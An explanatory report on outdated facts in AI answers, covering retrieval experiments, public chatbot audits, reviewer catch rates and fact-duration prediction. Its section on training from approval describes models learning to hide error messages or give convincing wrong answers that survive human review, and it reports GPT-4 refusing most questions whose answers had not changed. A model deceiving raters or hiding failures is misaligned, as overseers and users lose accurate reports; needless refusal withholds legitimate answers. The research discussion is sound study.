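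Each document in these tests was a single line with a year and a recommendation. A real guideline contains more text, some of which might reveal that it is outdated, and a real search usually returns several results. The HoH experiments were closer to a real search because they also included the current passage. Outdated text still did harm in those experiments, though much less often.

### Why a date is not enough

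Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the model discounts an old document when the prompt includes the year. They used 50 reversals for which official sources show exactly when the earlier advice stopped applying. They kept the document, question and answer options identical and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, choosing one date when the old advice was still valid and one when it was not.

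The score was how often the model chose the old answer on the valid date, minus how often it chose it on the later date. A model would score 1 if it always switched from the old answer on the later date, and 0 if the date had no effect. Two further versions of the prompt also included the date when the old advice stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
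|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched answers correctly in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases with dates alone, but they switched in nearly all of them with an end date.

The Chevron example shows why the end date matters so much. If a model reads the 2015 textbook and the prompt gives today's date as March 2025, neither date shows that the rule ended in June 2024. The model would have to remember the ruling and use it to override the textbook, which states the opposite. Age alone is also a poor reason to reject a document, since many court opinions from 1984 are still right. If the prompt includes the rule's end date, June 28, 2024, the model only has to recognize that March 2025 is later.

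Experiments on the models' internals support this explanation. Ahmed and colleagues used matching prompts, one in which the document was valid and one in which it had expired. When they copied the internal activations at the answering date from the valid prompt into the expired one, the model's preference moved strongly back towards the old answer. Copying the activations at the document's own date had almost no effect. The components that carried the information were also active when the models compared ordinary dates or judged whether a number was above a threshold. These tests used at most 20 cases per model, chosen because the model already switched correctly, so they show how a model uses an end date when it succeeds.

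### Sorting documents by age

Another approach is to keep the old document from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues tried a re-ranker that scored each document as follows:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text contains wording about replacing earlier advice

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the index to 1 for the newest. Each question had one current and two outdated documents. With accurate dates, the re-ranker lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. In law, Qwen's rate fell from 64% to 54%. More than half of the correct answers still went wrong for both models in both fields.

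The method also depends on correct dates. Without dates, the changes ranged from a gain of 4.0 points to a loss of 1.1. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document in any of the four fields. A website redesign that stamps the current date on every page could cause this error.

Sorting by date can also push out the answer. Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, tested 130 changes taken from software fixes, such as a setting changed from one value to another. Putting the most recent statements first reduced answers with the old value to about 1%, but the model attempted only 72 of the 130 questions. Recent statements about other subjects had probably displaced the one containing the answer.

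A program that keeps notes for a model can avoid this by recording, for each subject, the current value and the one it replaced. Yadav, whose company makes such software, found that this method gave 98.5% accuracy. When he had the program read the old statements again, it treated them as new and restored the old values, and accuracy fell to 10.8%.

A program that has only the order in which statements arrived can't fully avoid this failure. Suppose it reads the textbook with the Chevron rule, then *Loper Bright*, then the textbook again. The correct record is that courts no longer defer. If the third document is instead a new ruling that restores Chevron, the program receives the same sequence of values (deference, no deference, deference), but the correct record is the opposite. It will therefore get one of the two cases wrong. Yadav added a rule that a replaced value can never return, which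 brought accuracy back to 97.7% but would make the program miss a real restoration. He ran each test once, with small models, and tried the rule on the same cases that had exposed the fault, but the logical argument doesn't depend on those results.

### Assistants that resume an old conversation

Some assistants keep notes on a user's plans for weeks, and those notes go out of date as time passes. For *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) created conversations in which a user books an appointment, such as a medical check-up on May 6, and the assistant notes that the user should fast beforehand and bring certain documents. The user returns on June 5 and asks how to plan the evening. The assistant can check a clock, so its answer should treat the appointment as past but leave open whether the user went.

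The four models that display their reasoning checked the clock in 157 of 168 conversations where the user had not given the date. In a separate test, they compared dates almost perfectly. Yet of 346 answers with visible reasoning given after the appointment, 120 treated it as still to come, even though the reasoning for 116 of these included the fact that the date had passed.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this error in 58 of 87 answers, Qwen3.5 in 53 of 88, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 84. When Su and colleagues stated in the input that the scheduled date had passed, the error disappeared in all five models they tested. Just over half of the answers then contained wording associated with a completed appointment, although the notes didn't show whether the user had attended. That count came from a word list and includes cautious mentions, so it overstates how many answers treated the appointment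 as completed. The conversations were invented and in Chinese, and other models graded the answers.

Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar gap between recognising old advice and rejecting it. Asked directly, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones, so its labels did not separate old from current advice very well. In a separate prompt that told it to follow the document, it still failed on 35 of the 53 questions it could answer without the document. A model's displayed reasoning may include the right date or a suitable doubt, but a reviewer still has to check that the final answer takes it into account.

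### What the human labellers were shown

Language models did most of the grading in these studies. Only Ahmed and colleagues asked people to sort current answers from outdated ones, and they did so to check their automatic judge. Two PhD students from outside the project labelled 200 answers, 50 from each field, as current, superseded or unclear. They agreed on 76% of the answers (Cohen's kappa 0.621). A third person settled the 48 disagreements, and the automatic judge matched the final labels on 185 answers.

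The paper says that the students worked blind and saw short case descriptions and the models' stored answers. It doesn't say whether they also saw the current and superseded reference answers, which the automatic judge had, so they may have been working from memory. If they did see them, they had to match a text to one of two known answers, and the 48 disagreements show that even this is harder than it seems. If they didn't, the task was close to review without sources.

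The paper reports how often the students agreed with each other, so neither reading shows how often each of them recognised a superseded answer. The disagreements do set an upper limit on their accuracy. At least one of the two labels must have been wrong in each of the 48 cases, so at least 48 of the 400 original labels, or 12%, differed from the final ones.

### What a citation can confirm

Most of the overturned answers in the medical tests repeated the outdated recommendation that the model had just read. A citation to that document would have supported the outdated claim, as with the Chevron textbook, so checking it would only have made a reviewer more confident in the answer.

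A model may answer from a copy of a page stored the day before, while its citation links to the live page. If the publisher has corrected the page since, a reviewer who follows the link will see that it contradicts the answer and catch the error. The reviewer may also wrongly conclude that the model invented the claim, which was on the page a day earlier.

A link to a page doesn't show that the model read it. In Chen and colleagues' test on 90 busy homepages, xAI's service cited the page in nearly every answer, including the 46% of answers with a statement that the model could not read the page. Users also can't see how old a copy of a page is, because none of the services shows them when it fetched the page. Anthropic's developer interface does include this time.

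A reviewer with a citation has, at best, the document and its publication date. With the same information, the large models could not tell valid advice from expired advice in most cases. If the citation also gave an end date, the reviewer would not have to search for something newer. Ahmed and colleagues recommend that retrieval systems record when documents stop applying and what replaced them, but they tested this information only on models, not on people.

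## Audits of AI assistants in public use

Controlled tests show how an old document can change a model's answer, but they don't measure how often outdated answers reach people who use ordinary chatbots. Audits come closer, because auditors put questions to products the public already uses. Checkers then grade the replies against the correct answers. Many recent audits cover news and elections, where a fact can change overnight and a wrong date can keep someone from voting.

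### The same 22 questions every day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) focuses more on outdated answers than most audits do. Staff at the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some questions were simple and factual, while others dealt with contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. According to the Turkish news channel TRT Haber, the chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and the test began in mid-July. If each chatbot answered each question once a day, there would be about 7,700 answers.

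The staff annotated the answers by hand, with benchmark answers to compare them against, on five criteria:

- Factuality: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- Transparency: whether the answer cites good sources and admits uncertainty.
- Timeliness: whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be old.
- Consistency: whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
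- Civic responsibility: whether the answer is balanced and avoids spreading misinformation.

The chatbots gave reliable, accurate answers to many of the questions, and none repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current.

Chatbots sometimes give answers that were once true but are now outdated. TRT Haber reports that on September 15 DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. When Full Fact asked how much money asylum seekers get, several chatbots gave a weekly rate of £8.86, and Gemini and Claude sometimes gave it as the current rate, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Several chatbots correctly said that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but on other days they said 2022,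 the year of the team's previous win.

Some wrong answers had causes other than outdated information. On August 4, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Full Fact's checkers worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to August 1, which was 14,526, so its answer wrongly included people who arrived on August 1. Several chatbots also presented rules from one UK nation as if they applied throughout the UK.

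Gemini must have looked up recent figures for its small-boats answer, since no model could have learned an August 1 total in training by August 4. DeepSeek's answer about Starmer looks more like it came from training data, though it could also have come from an old web page.

Full Fact found the inconsistency because it asked its questions every day. An auditor who asked the football question only once could have recorded a correct answer and missed the wrong ones. However, 70 answers to one question are much weaker evidence about a chatbot than answers to 70 different questions. With only 22 questions, the results depend heavily on which subjects Full Fact picked.

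An earlier audit, the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*, also found outdated figures. One chatbot gave the threshold for declaring political donations as £7,500 for parties and £1,500 for individual candidates. The candidates' figure was still correct, but the parties' threshold had risen to £11,180 in November 2023. A reader who knew the candidates' threshold might have trusted both figures.

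### News answers in 14 languages

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest international audits of AI answers about news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Professional journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs.

Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports significant issues in 45% of AI assistants' answers. Sourcing problems affected 31% and accuracy problems 20%. If the 45% includes every answer with an accuracy problem, then 25% of all answers had significant issues but none with accuracy. Quoting the 45% as the share of wrong answers more than doubles the accuracy figure.

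These headline figures do not include a separate figure for outdated answers. The BBC's earlier study, which Tech.co's *Study* summarises, found significant issues in half of the answers. Some were outdated, including one about Nicola Sturgeon, who had left office as Scotland's first minister about 18 months before.

The first study came from a single broadcaster and the second from 22, so the drop from half to 45% doesn't show that assistants improved. For this reason, the full report by the EBU and BBC compares the BBC's two rounds separately. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, by which time developers had released several newer models.

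### Two very different figures for one election

The American midterm elections of November 3, 2026 prompted several audits. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, published the first of its two audits in May. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on politics, health and foreign affairs. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and for Grok the figure was nearly 52%.

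Forum AI graded the responses with its own AI model, which it had built with input from people with decades of experience in foreign affairs and geopolitics. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, describes the more than 12,500 responses as "expert-judged". Both descriptions may be fair if experts shaped the grader's standards, but neither means that an expert read every answer.

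The news story gives no figure for how often the grader agreed with a person. *LLMLagBench* warns that an automatic grader could accept a plausible outdated answer. A grader with old knowledge could also mark a current answer wrong.

Forum AI also claimed that the answers with the most professional appearance and the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain factual errors. If that is right, readers who treat citations as a sign of quality would trust the wrong answers most. But length may be a simpler explanation. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 5 claims has about a 10% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 25 claims has about a 40% chance. Longer answers probably also have more citations and look more thorough. To test whether length explains the pattern, Forum AI would have to compare errors per claim, or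 compare answers of similar length.

Forum AI's second study covered eight models and found an error in almost 40% of election answers, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* (2026). The models did worse on questions about how to vote than on questions about the candidates. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave November 3 as Pennsylvania's deadline for requesting a mail-in ballot, a week after the real one. That was election day, so the model probably mixed up the two dates rather than repeating an old rule. Claude listed "former school superintendent" among a congressman's credentials because it had confused him with someone else. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) points out that AFP did not report how many questions Forum AI asked or how it scored the answers.

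Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers the same election. The nonprofit commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to collect answers from seven AI platforms about 63 close races, using the wording of popular Google autocomplete searches. In a sample from October, 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error, just over an eighth of Forum AI's figure.

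On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of the answers in the October sample were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The 13.9% figure does not separate answers that had once been right from those that never were. One in three of Claude's voting answers was outdated or inaccurate, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

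In an example from NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Claude gave a Michigan voter deadlines for registering online and by mail that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that part of the research had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good said its internal study had found similar results in the developer interface and the web version. Anthropic's objection is reasonable in general, because Chen and colleagues found that search services and consumer apps do not always handle stored pages alike, and the nonprofit ran the comparison itself.

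### Links that fail or lead elsewhere

A reader who doubts an answer can check it by following its links, if they work. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news story, for Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave each tool an excerpt from every article, 1,600 queries in all. They asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The task should have been easy, because they had chosen excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

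The tools often gave incorrect or speculative answers when they could have declined to answer. They also produced fabricated links and cited syndicated or copied versions of articles instead of the originals. The paid chatbots gave more confidently incorrect answers than the free versions. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee accurate citations.

This test measured attribution, so it doesn't show how often the tools get the news itself wrong. A correct answer may come with a dead link. A reviewer can at least see that an invented link doesn't work, but a working link to an old page gives no visible sign of a problem. Copied articles add another risk because a publisher that corrects its own page may have no control over the copies, so a reader sent to a copy may find the uncorrected text.

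Working links also differ in how much they help. In Forum AI's first study, 35% of the answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled media such as China's *Global Times* or Russia's RT. When Innovating for the Public Good asked voting questions in Spanish, only 15% of the citations to official sources led to a page in Spanish, so a voter who reads only Spanish could not use the others to check the answer.

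### Legal research tools

Some AI tools for lawyers answer questions from databases of cases and statutes, and vendors market them partly on reliability. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues audited three such tools: Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They fixed their method and more than 200 questions in advance and graded the answers by hand. Some questions depended on overruled cases or other changes in the law.

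Magesh and colleagues found that the legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database. They count both outdated and invented rules as hallucinations, so the range, like the election figures, does not separate the two. The results also apply to the products as they were in 2024.

These questions were harder than most of those in the election audits, and the checkers needed legal training to grade them. A fact checker can confirm a registration deadline on one official page, but confirming that a legal rule is still good law requires looking for later cases that might have changed it.

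### Why the error rates differ

The table lists the audits with an overall rate. None of the rates measures quite the same thing as another.

| Audit | Questions | Graders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | News and current affairs | Journalists | 45% with a significant issue, 20% with an accuracy problem |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | News topics, including elections | Forum AI's own model | 36% of election answers with a factual error |
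| Innovating for the Public Good | Popular Google searches about close races | Dewey Digital, using its own software | 5.1% with a clear factual error |
| Magesh and colleagues | Legal research | Researchers, by hand | 17% to 33% with a hallucination |

How an audit defines failure can change its result more than which chatbot it tests. Forum AI found that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only 36% contained a factual error. In the October sample from Innovating for the Public Good, counting misleading claims along with clear errors raises the rate from 5.1% to 10.9%.

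The error rate depends just as much on the choice of questions. The same October sample gives 5.1% for all questions and 13.9% for questions about voting, though the second figure also uses a somewhat broader definition. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation in London, tested six models with 2,400 prompts about ten states. It chose the states partly because their election rules had recently changed or might soon change, which made outdated answers likely. A high error rate for these states would not apply to states with stable rules. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) also gives a single score for accuracy and timeliness, so it counts an outdated rule the same as an invented one.

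Graders make mistakes too, and when true errors are rare their false alarms can dominate the result:

measured error rate = (true error rate × grader's catch rate) + (share of correct answers × grader's false alarm rate)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the grader catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the correct ones. It flags 45 wrong answers and 95 correct ones, so the measured error rate is 14%, nearly three times the true rate of 5%. The news reports about Forum AI's grader don't show whether this happened. An auditor can find out by having people recheck a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged answers.

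Refusals also complicate the comparison. Innovating for the Public Good reports that 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. If a chatbot declines 32 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, its error rate is 10% of all questions but about 15% of the 68 it answered. A chatbot can also lower the first rate by refusing more often.

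Most of these audits tested products that could search the web. The Tow Center chose tools with live search, and Dewey Digital's collection of 151,872 answers contains about ten citations per answer. The rates therefore depend on both the models and the pages online on the day of the test. In late October, three AI tools repeated an unfounded allegation against a Texas Senate candidate when the monitoring company NewsGuard asked about it. When AFP asked again after fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, the tools cited the fact-checkers.

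Most audits lack a baseline, so they can't show whether a reader would have done better without the chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is an exception. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false claims from Chinese, Iranian and Russian sources and put them to chatbots, AI summaries and ordinary search engines. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They also left false claims unchallenged less often than the search engines did, while the AI summaries did worse. However, fact-checkers had already written about these fabricated claims. A search engine might compare better on a question about a changed deadline, where the official page is often the first result.

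The audits do not establish a trend. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that the accuracy of AI platforms is improving, although answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI to common voter questions are still incomplete and inconsistent. Forum AI's figure rose from 36% to almost 40% between its two studies, but the number of models covered also rose, from four to eight.

### What readers would have noticed

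Auditors grade against correct answers that they have looked up or taken from a benchmark, so they can count the wrong answers that reach readers but can't tell how many an ordinary reader would have caught. Full Fact's examples suggest that this share could vary widely. Most people in Britain would probably have noticed the wrong prime minister. Far fewer know the weekly asylum rate, and people who ask about it, like voters who ask for a registration deadline, mostly don't already know the answer.

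In a September 2025 survey of 4,189 British adults, about half of the AI users trusted the information they received to a great or reasonable extent, as did two-thirds of frequent users, according to Which?'s *Can you trust AI*. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, notes that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. But a person's general trust in chatbots doesn't show whether they will spot a particular mistake.

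To measure a catch rate, researchers would have to show the audited answers, both right and wrong, to people without the benchmark and record which ones they reject. TRT Haber reports that Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots used the same confident tone whether an answer was correct, outdated or about something that had not happened yet. This is a reason to expect that people would accept many of the wrong answers.

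## Why an outdated answer is hard to recognise from its text

In principle, readers who have only an answer's text should notice an outdated claim less often than a fabricated one. An outdated claim was once correct, so its names, figures and wording fit together as they do in a correct answer. A fabricated claim contains invented details, which may contradict each other or what the reader knows.

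*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) includes two example answers whose errors differ in how easy they are to notice. One says that Justice Ginsburg dissented from the U.S. Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision because she wanted to leave marriage policy to the states. She joined the majority, and anyone who knows her record would find the answer odd. The other correctly describes the undue-burden test from *Casey* but says it still governs abortion restrictions in 2026, although it has been overruled.

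The same answer can be right or wrong depending on the date the question asks about. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether language models notice when an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. For each of 48 replacements, they paired an answer citing the old standard with two versions of a question, one about a date before the replacement, which made the answer right, and one about a date after it, which made the answer wrong. A reviewer who judges by the age of the citation will treat both cases alike. One model in their pilot did this, objecting to almost every old citation regardless of the date in the question.

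### Fabricated answers can look ordinary too

The claim that readers can recognise a fabricated answer from its text is weaker. When Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama 2 who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Tuchel, a former coach. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it named Bilić, who had never held the job. A reader who doesn't follow Croatian football has no more reason to doubt Bilić than Tuchel. The models' internal processing was also nearly the same for outdated and fabricated names, and Elbadry and colleagues say this is why a model's confidence doesn't distinguish them. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents false answers that models gave with high certainty even though they had the knowledge to answer correctly.

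These measurements are of models, so they don't show what readers notice, but they suggest that how much easier fabricated errors are to spot depends on the reader. Almost anyone would notice an absurd invention, but only someone who knows the field would catch a plausible but wrong name.

A user can also ask the question again in different words. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sort confident errors by whether rewording the question corrects them. If at least one rewording produces the correct answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after a trick question. People readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah. If every rewording produces a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation. One cause of confabulation is that the fact is newer than the model's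 training data. About ten rewordings were enough to sort errors fairly reliably.

An answer that changes when the question is reworded is therefore a warning sign, but an answer that stays the same may still be outdated. If a change is missing from the model's training data, the model will probably give the old answer every time. Rewording is more likely to bring out the newer answer if the change came before the training cutoff, because the weights may contain both answers, as they often did in LLaMA 2.

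### What the reviewer can still use

A reviewer without sources has five kinds of clue:

- **Own knowledge.** This exposes an outdated claim if the reviewer has heard of the change.
- **Dates in the text.** "As of 2022" tells the reader how old a figure is. "Currently" is much less useful. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the present year implied by chat models' answers was within a year of the end of their later training data, so "currently" may refer to that time and not to the day someone reads the answer.
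- **Contradictions.** An answer may name one person as minister and then mention a successor. But facts from the same year usually agree with each other, so an answer that is outdated throughout can be perfectly consistent.
- **The model's cutoff.** Without a search, a model can't know about later changes. Its effective cutoff for the subject may be earlier still.
- **How fast facts of that kind change.** A list of a club's players needs more suspicion than the height of a mountain.

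Knowing how quickly a kind of fact changes helps even a reviewer who knows nothing about the particular fact, and researchers have tried to estimate this speed automatically.

### Predicting how long a fact will last

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, introduced fact-duration prediction, in which a program estimates how long a statement stays true. For example, the statement that Athens hosted the last Summer Olympics stays true for four years. They trained BERT, a small language model, mainly on facts with start and end dates from the public database Wikidata. Its estimate was within three years of the true duration for 65% of test facts, compared with 11% for a program that always predicted the average duration.

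A simple model shows what such an estimate can do. Suppose facts of one kind last T years on average, and each has the same chance of changing in any month, however long it has already lasted. After t years:

share changed = 1 − exp(−t/T)

| Time since the model's knowledge ends | Facts that last 4 years on average | Facts that last 20 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 22% | 5% |
| 3 years | 53% | 14% |
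| 5 years | 71% | 22% |

The age of a model's knowledge should be counted from its effective cutoff, the date when its knowledge of a subject actually ends. If the stated cutoff was a year ago but the model's knowledge of the subject is two years older than that, 53% of the faster-changing facts are out of date, rather than the 22% calculated from the stated cutoff.

In a rough check using Zhang and Choi's test questions, 157 of 322 (49%) had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018. The formula gives that share over three years if answers last about four and a half years on average. The questions came from a set chosen for time-dependent answers, so 49% is far too high for questions in general. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 10% of questions in six popular test sets have answers that change at all.

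The formula assumes that the chance of an answer changing is constant over time, which is wrong for facts that change on a schedule. If a president serves a fixed four-year term, an answer learned just after the inauguration will almost certainly still be correct a year later, while one learned just before a successor takes over will almost certainly be outdated by then. The formula gives a 22% chance of being outdated in both cases.

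Zhang and Choi's program also did not account for when a fact became true. It estimated that the answer to when a volcano last erupted in Iceland would stay correct for ten years. In 2018 the answer was 2010, so that estimate put the next eruption around 2020. But the program counted the ten years from 2018, so it still treated 2010 as the correct answer after the eruption of March 2021.

### Which claims to check

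A reviewer who knows how long a type of claim usually stays true can estimate how likely it is to be outdated, but can't tell from that whether it is. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims that last four years on average and 100 that last twenty, all correct a year ago. About 22 of the shorter-lived claims and 5 of the longer-lived ones would now be outdated. A reviewer with a search engine who looks up only the shorter-lived claims would find 22 of the 27 errors while checking only half the claims. A reviewer without sources who rejects all the shorter-lived claims would catch the same 22 errors but also reject 78 correct claims.

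Zhang and Choi's results show the same limit. They took two question-answering systems trained on 2018 answers, tested them on 2021 answers, and lowered each system's confidence in facts that had probably expired:

adjusted confidence = original confidence × estimated chance that the fact lasts longer than the time elapsed

The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.13 for one system and from 0.43 to 0.24 for the other. But the systems became hardly any better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The first system's AUROC stayed at 0.77 and the second's rose from 0.63 to 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. Lowering an old system's confidence by the same amount for every answer achieved most of the improvement, narrowing the gaps to 0.18 and 0.26.

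Durations were more useful for deciding when to search. One of the systems correctly answered 17.4% of the questions from memory, and a system that always searched an updated copy of Wikipedia correctly answered 19.6%. Searching only when a fact had at least an even chance of having changed raised this to 20.5% and required searches on 46% of the questions. The gain over constant searching is only about three questions, so the main advantage is needing fewer searches.

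Pletenev and colleagues took on the simpler task of separating questions with stable answers from those with changing ones. They trained a classifier on questions labelled by linguists and drawn mostly from users of a chat assistant. It scored 0.91, where 1 is perfect and guessing gets 0.64, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.81. The classifier made mistakes on questions with superlatives, and labelled the question of which social network is the world's most popular as having a stable answer.

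A stable answer was a good sign that Llama 3.1 8B would get a question right, but an answer that could change was a much weaker sign that the model would get it wrong. Some answers also changed on no schedule. For example, a test set from 2017 gives Princess Beatrice as fifth in line to the British throne, but in 2025 it was Prince Harry.

### Reviewers with old knowledge

A reviewer's memory is the best of the five clues when it is current, but an outdated memory misleads them. Someone who learned at school that China has the largest population will accept that answer from an old model and reject "India" from a newer one. A reviewer who doesn't know the answer is better off, because they have a reason to look it up.

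The closest measurements are of answer keys. Grading with one is like relying on a reviewer who has learned nothing since the key was written. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked the keys of five widely used factual tests against answers from the web in July 2025. Among questions whose answers can change, 24% to 64% of the keys were outdated. One from 2023 still gave China as the most populous country.

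They also counted how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong under the answer key. This happened on 8% to 24% of such questions, depending on the model and the test, and GPT-4o mini had the highest rate on four of the five tests. A better-informed model gives more current answers, so more of its correct answers are marked wrong when the key is old. The figures are approximate because the current answers came from an automatic search. People who checked a sample of these answers judged about 90% faithful to the evidence the search had found.

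Unlike answer keys, people read the news and can feel unsure, which could help them catch outdated answers. But they also forget where and when they learned something, which could make them miss some. A newly qualified doctor and one who trained twenty years ago may therefore miss different errors in the same draft, even if they know the same amount.

### What a weak review leaves behind

An example with invented rates shows how much the catch rate matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and reviewers reject 35% of the wrong claims (the catch rate) and 10% of the correct ones (the false alarm rate). They accept 65 wrong claims and 810 correct ones, so 7.4% of the accepted claims are wrong, compared with 10% before the review. If the catch rate is 80% instead, they accept only 20 wrong claims and the share falls to 2.4%.

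The weaker review also discards more than two correct claims for every wrong one it removes. An organisation might accept this for drug doses, where one error can kill, but not for a list of restaurant opening hours.

Review can change the mix of errors as well as their number. Suppose half of the 100 wrong claims are outdated and half are fabricated, and reviewers catch 20% of the outdated ones and 50% of the fabricated ones. The overall catch rate is still 35%, but 40 of the 65 remaining errors are outdated. An experiment that used only fabricated errors would give a catch rate of 50%, which would imply that 5.8% of accepted claims were wrong, when the true figure is 7.4%.

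### When approval becomes the training signal

If developers train a model on reviewers' judgements, the errors that reviewers miss can become more common. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical version of this argument. They start from a standard formula for how a rater chooses between two outputs:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

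Here β measures how consistently the rater picks the better output. Lang and colleagues then suppose that the rater sees only part of what happened. The rater therefore has to estimate the true values from what is visible and from prior beliefs.

Suppose a rater compares an outdated answer that states the *Chevron* rule with one that states the law after *Loper Bright*, where a correct answer has a value of 1, a wrong one has a value of 0, and β = 5. A rater who has just read *Loper Bright* chooses the old rule less than 1% of the time. A rater without sources who thinks the old rule is 80% likely to be right, and the new one 20%, chooses the old rule 95% of the time. Both raters apply the same standard, but their choices would train the model in opposite directions.

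Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of this kind, training favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater. When this differs from the best behaviour, the model makes its work look better than it is, sacrifices something to make a good impression, or both. In their main example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A user who takes the absence of error messages as a sign of success will prefer an assistant that hides them to one that shows them.

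An outdated answer can be hard to recognise even when the model has no intention to mislead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes mistakes, where a system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, where it does so knowingly. Its examples of misalignment include confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny although the system knows they are wrong. A model that has no information about *Loper Bright* makes a mistake when it gives the old rule. A model that learned of the ruling but gives the old rule because raters preferred it is closer to misalignment, since the paper's broad definition of knowing includes biases that a system picked up in training.

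The size of the effect is uncertain because the proof describes an ideal end point, while real training uses limited data and many kinds of feedback. A rater who has no idea which answer is right will choose each one half the time, which adds noise without favouring either. Training moves the model towards the old answer only if raters have a reason to prefer it, such as outdated knowledge or a more persuasive explanation. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) used human evaluators to test the broader prediction that training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing.

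### Possible remedies

Adding reviewers helps less than it seems. Suppose three reviewers each have a catch rate of 35% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can reject a claim, the catch rate rises to 73%, but the false alarm rate rises to 27%. If two of the three have to agree, the catch rate falls to 28%, because most wrong claims get fewer than two objections. Reviewers' errors on outdated claims are also unlikely to be independent. Three lawyers who learned the same rule before 2024 and missed the ruling that changed it will all accept the outdated claim. Reviewers who trained at different times, or follow different news, are more likely to catch each other's errors.

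A model can also decline to answer when a fact may have changed, which warns the reader in a way a confident answer does not, but it is difficult to do this selectively. In 2023, Zhang and Choi put their 322 questions to GPT-4, with its knowledge cutoff and the current date in the instructions. It declined 95% of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, but also 79% of those whose answers had not. It also didn't indicate how often an answer was likely to change, which would have helped a user decide whether to look it up.

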